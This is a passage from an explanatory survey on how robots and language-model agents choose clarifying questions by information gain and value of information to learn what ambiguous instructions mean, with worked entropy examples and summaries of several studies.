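When the demonstrations leave doubt, the robot can show the person two paths and ask which is better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the pair with the highest information gain, which is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, this time in bits instead of nats:

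H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely readings give 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.6 for "laptop" and 0.4 for "person" give 0.97 bits.

The information gain can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights w, so it measures how unreliably the person answers.

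Suppose the robot asks the person to choose between A and B. Someone worried about the laptop should choose A, and someone worried about their own clearance should choose B. If people never make mistakes, the second term is zero and the answer provides the full 0.97 bits. If they choose the wrong path one time in ten, the calculation is:

1. The probability that the person answers "A" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits.
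2. A one-in-ten chance of a mistake has an entropy of 0.47 bits.
3. The information gain is 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits.

The probability of "laptop" rises to 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93 after the answer "A" and falls to 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14 after "B".

A choice between A and D is much harder. A is only five centimetres better for the laptop, and D is only ten centimetres better for the person. If mistakes become more common as the difference in reward shrinks, following the same exponential formula as before, the answer provides almost no information.

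| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, no mistakes | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| A or B, one mistake in ten | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| A or D, same person | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would ask about A and D, because it can hardly predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular earlier method, has an extreme form of this fault, giving its best possible score to a question that offers two identical paths. They also describe a robot that is learning how fast to move and asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better.

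In user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and in both simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. Choosing questions this way relies on a model of how often people make mistakes, so an inaccurate model can lead to poor questions.

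### Questions in words

A language model can also write questions for the person to answer in words. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, found that having the model write possible solutions first helps. Their system samples a few candidate questions and a set of solutions that fit the request. It works out how each solution would answer each question, then asks the question with the highest information gain. If the solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question divides them in half.

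The same approach could work for reward functions. Suppose a model writes ten drafts for "Stay away", and six measure the distance to the laptop while four measure the distance to the person. Asking "Do you mean the laptop?" would provide 0.97 bits of information. Asking whether the cup should stay upright would provide none if all ten drafts include a penalty for tilting it.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their system on an animal guessing game with ten questions per game. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the system did better than simply prompting the model for a good question. It did much worse when it weighted the sampled animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, which is further evidence that such probabilities are a poor guide to what someone has in mind. The system's advantage over simple prompting was smaller with the more capable GPT-4o-mini, and may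 be smaller still with current models.

Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. In a second test, where the system had to work out what a computer program should do, asking for the correct output for a given input was more useful than asking whether a proposed output was right. But open questions take more effort to answer, and the system treats every answer as true.

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) take that effort into account in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*. Their service robot has to find out which of several similar objects the user wants. An image-language model lists visible attributes of each object, such as colour and shape, and the system asks about the attribute that narrows the choice most. They warn that choosing questions without considering how easy they are to answer can lead to wrong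 or uncertain answers.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that the distance to the laptop varies from one attempt to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just too busy to show it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ:

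P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The attention βᵢ and the weight wᵢ appear only as a product. If the attention is zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the weight is, including zero. More demonstrations given with the same lack of attention won't help determine the weight.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to work out how much variation is normal for each one. It then tells the person which features are uncertain and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

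But the person has already struggled to demonstrate those features, so a later method has them choose between two trajectories instead. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups and give each a different prior.

| Group | Evidence | Prior for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Relevant, and varies little | The estimate from the demonstrations |
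| Underspecified | Relevant, but varies a lot | No preference for any value |
| Irrelevant | GPT-5.2 judges that it doesn't matter | Close to zero |

GPT-5.2 judges the relevance of each feature ten times, and the majority judgment is used. A larger majority for "irrelevant" makes the prior hold the feature's weight more firmly near zero.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so choosing questions by information gain tends to produce pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

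Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. They covered 20 combinations of poorly taught features and scored the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 combinations.

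In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

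That participant's doubt matches a weakness in the simulations. When only one feature was underspecified, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then got worse. If the person considers only the distance to the laptop when answering, the robot can't learn how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. As the robot became more certain that the laptop mattered, the weights on the other features shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person consider more features again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

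The researchers made the problem easier by telling participants what the robot's goals should be and giving the system the correct grouping of features. The study is therefore good evidence that targeted questions help once a robot has identified which features were badly taught. In the simulations, the robot had to group the features itself. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded a good estimate and needed several answers to recover it.

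### Keeping track of possible meanings

In these experiments the features are fixed in advance. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, have a language model propose what could be unclear about a request. Their system calls each open point a dimension. For "Stay away", one dimension might be the object, with the values "laptop" and "person", and another the distance, with the values "near", "medium" and "far". BALAR then works in a loop:

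1. The model labels each value as likely, neutral or unlikely, and the system converts the labels into probabilities.
2. The model writes possible questions and uses the same labels to estimate how someone with each meaning in mind would answer.
3. The system asks the question with the highest information gain and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. If the remaining questions seem unable to remove enough uncertainty in the rounds left, the model proposes a new dimension and new questions about it.

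The language model supplies only the labels, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The labels could still be wrong. The system also assumes that the dimensions are independent, but someone who means the laptop may well have a different distance in mind from someone who means themselves.

Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on detective cases, puzzles and medical diagnoses, with another language model playing the user. It chose the right answer in 67.9% of 140 medical cases, with up to ten questions per case. Accuracy fell to 61.4% when a language model picked the questions, 58.6% when the system couldn't add dimensions and 52.1% when it picked questions at random. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so BALAR's advantage over letting a language model pick the questions is less certain than its advantage over picking them at random.

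Adding dimensions seems to address the problem of missing readings, but BALAR adds them only when its probabilities are too spread out. In these medical tests, it treated a probability of 90% as high enough to stop. It would also have stopped, without looking for another explanation, in the case of the robot that became 97% sure of "laptop" when the person meant a phone.

*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a system that tracks possible meanings without probabilities. CLUE controls a four-legged robot with an arm, and GPT-5.1 keeps a written record of what is confirmed, suspected, ruled out and still uncertain. The robot reduces the uncertainty by looking around, not by asking questions.

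One task was to find the barrel with hazardous contents. The robot identified three possible barrels from its map. It inspected them and found that one wasn't a barrel and that tarpaulins covered the other two. It removed the tarpaulins, read the signs underneath and found the barrel that contained dangerous chemicals.

CLUE succeeded in 13 of 15 tasks. A version with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14, and one that planned everything in advance from its map succeeded in 3. The robot attempted each task only once, so these figures are rough, but the gap between 13 and 3 is large.

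In one of CLUE's two kinds of failure, a user asked for something to carry the robot outside, and CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart. Inspecting the box more closely wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the doubt was about what the user wanted. *Clarify the User or Verify the World? (2026)* trains a model to question the user when the goal is unclear and to check the world when the next action is unclear.

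### Tired people and missing features

Every question takes some of the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative for every question.

The question with the highest information gain can still be the wrong one to ask, because information gain doesn't measure how much the answer will improve the robot's behaviour. In the earlier example with an unknown threshold, "Is 40 centimetres enough?" provides 1 bit, because yes and no are equally likely, and "Away from which?" provides 0.97 bits. But path A is the best of the four whether the answer to the first question is yes or no, so asking it doesn't improve the robot's choice, while asking the second raises the expected reward by 0.40.

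In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) measure the value of a question by how much the answer is expected to increase reward. Their system, REVOIR, asks only if that increase outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Asking first often had no benefit when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, though some mistakes, such as spilling coffee on a laptop, are harder to correct.

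Choosing between trajectories takes less physical effort than demonstrating, but it isn't clear that it takes less thought. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from the earlier study who had guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand was rated 3.8 out of 100 for choosing and 31.7 for demonstrating. With physical demand excluded, the average workload was 20.1 for choosing and 22.7 for demonstrating, which was not a significant difference.

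No choice of questions helps directly if the right feature isn't among the candidates. Suppose the person cares about a phone that is equally far from paths A and B. They would then choose between the paths at random, but if they answer "A", the robot still assigns a 93% probability to their having meant the laptop.

The robot might notice the problem by asking the same question twice. If the person makes one mistake in ten, their two answers should differ 18% of the time, whereas random answers would differ half the time. A quicker way is to let people say that the options are about equal, as Bıyık and colleagues do in some of their simulations. Someone who has no preference between A and B probably isn't thinking of the laptop or their own clearance. Inconsistent answers or a reply of "about equal" would be a reason to ask an open question and add a feature from the answer, much as FLEX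 adds features from corrections.

A feature can also be on the list but measure the wrong thing. In Merker and colleagues' demonstration with a real robot carrying a knife, the stove feature was the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the edge and still score as fairly far away. If people rejected such paths, the robot could respond only by changing the weight on the distance to the centre. Making it avoid the edge would require new code for the feature.
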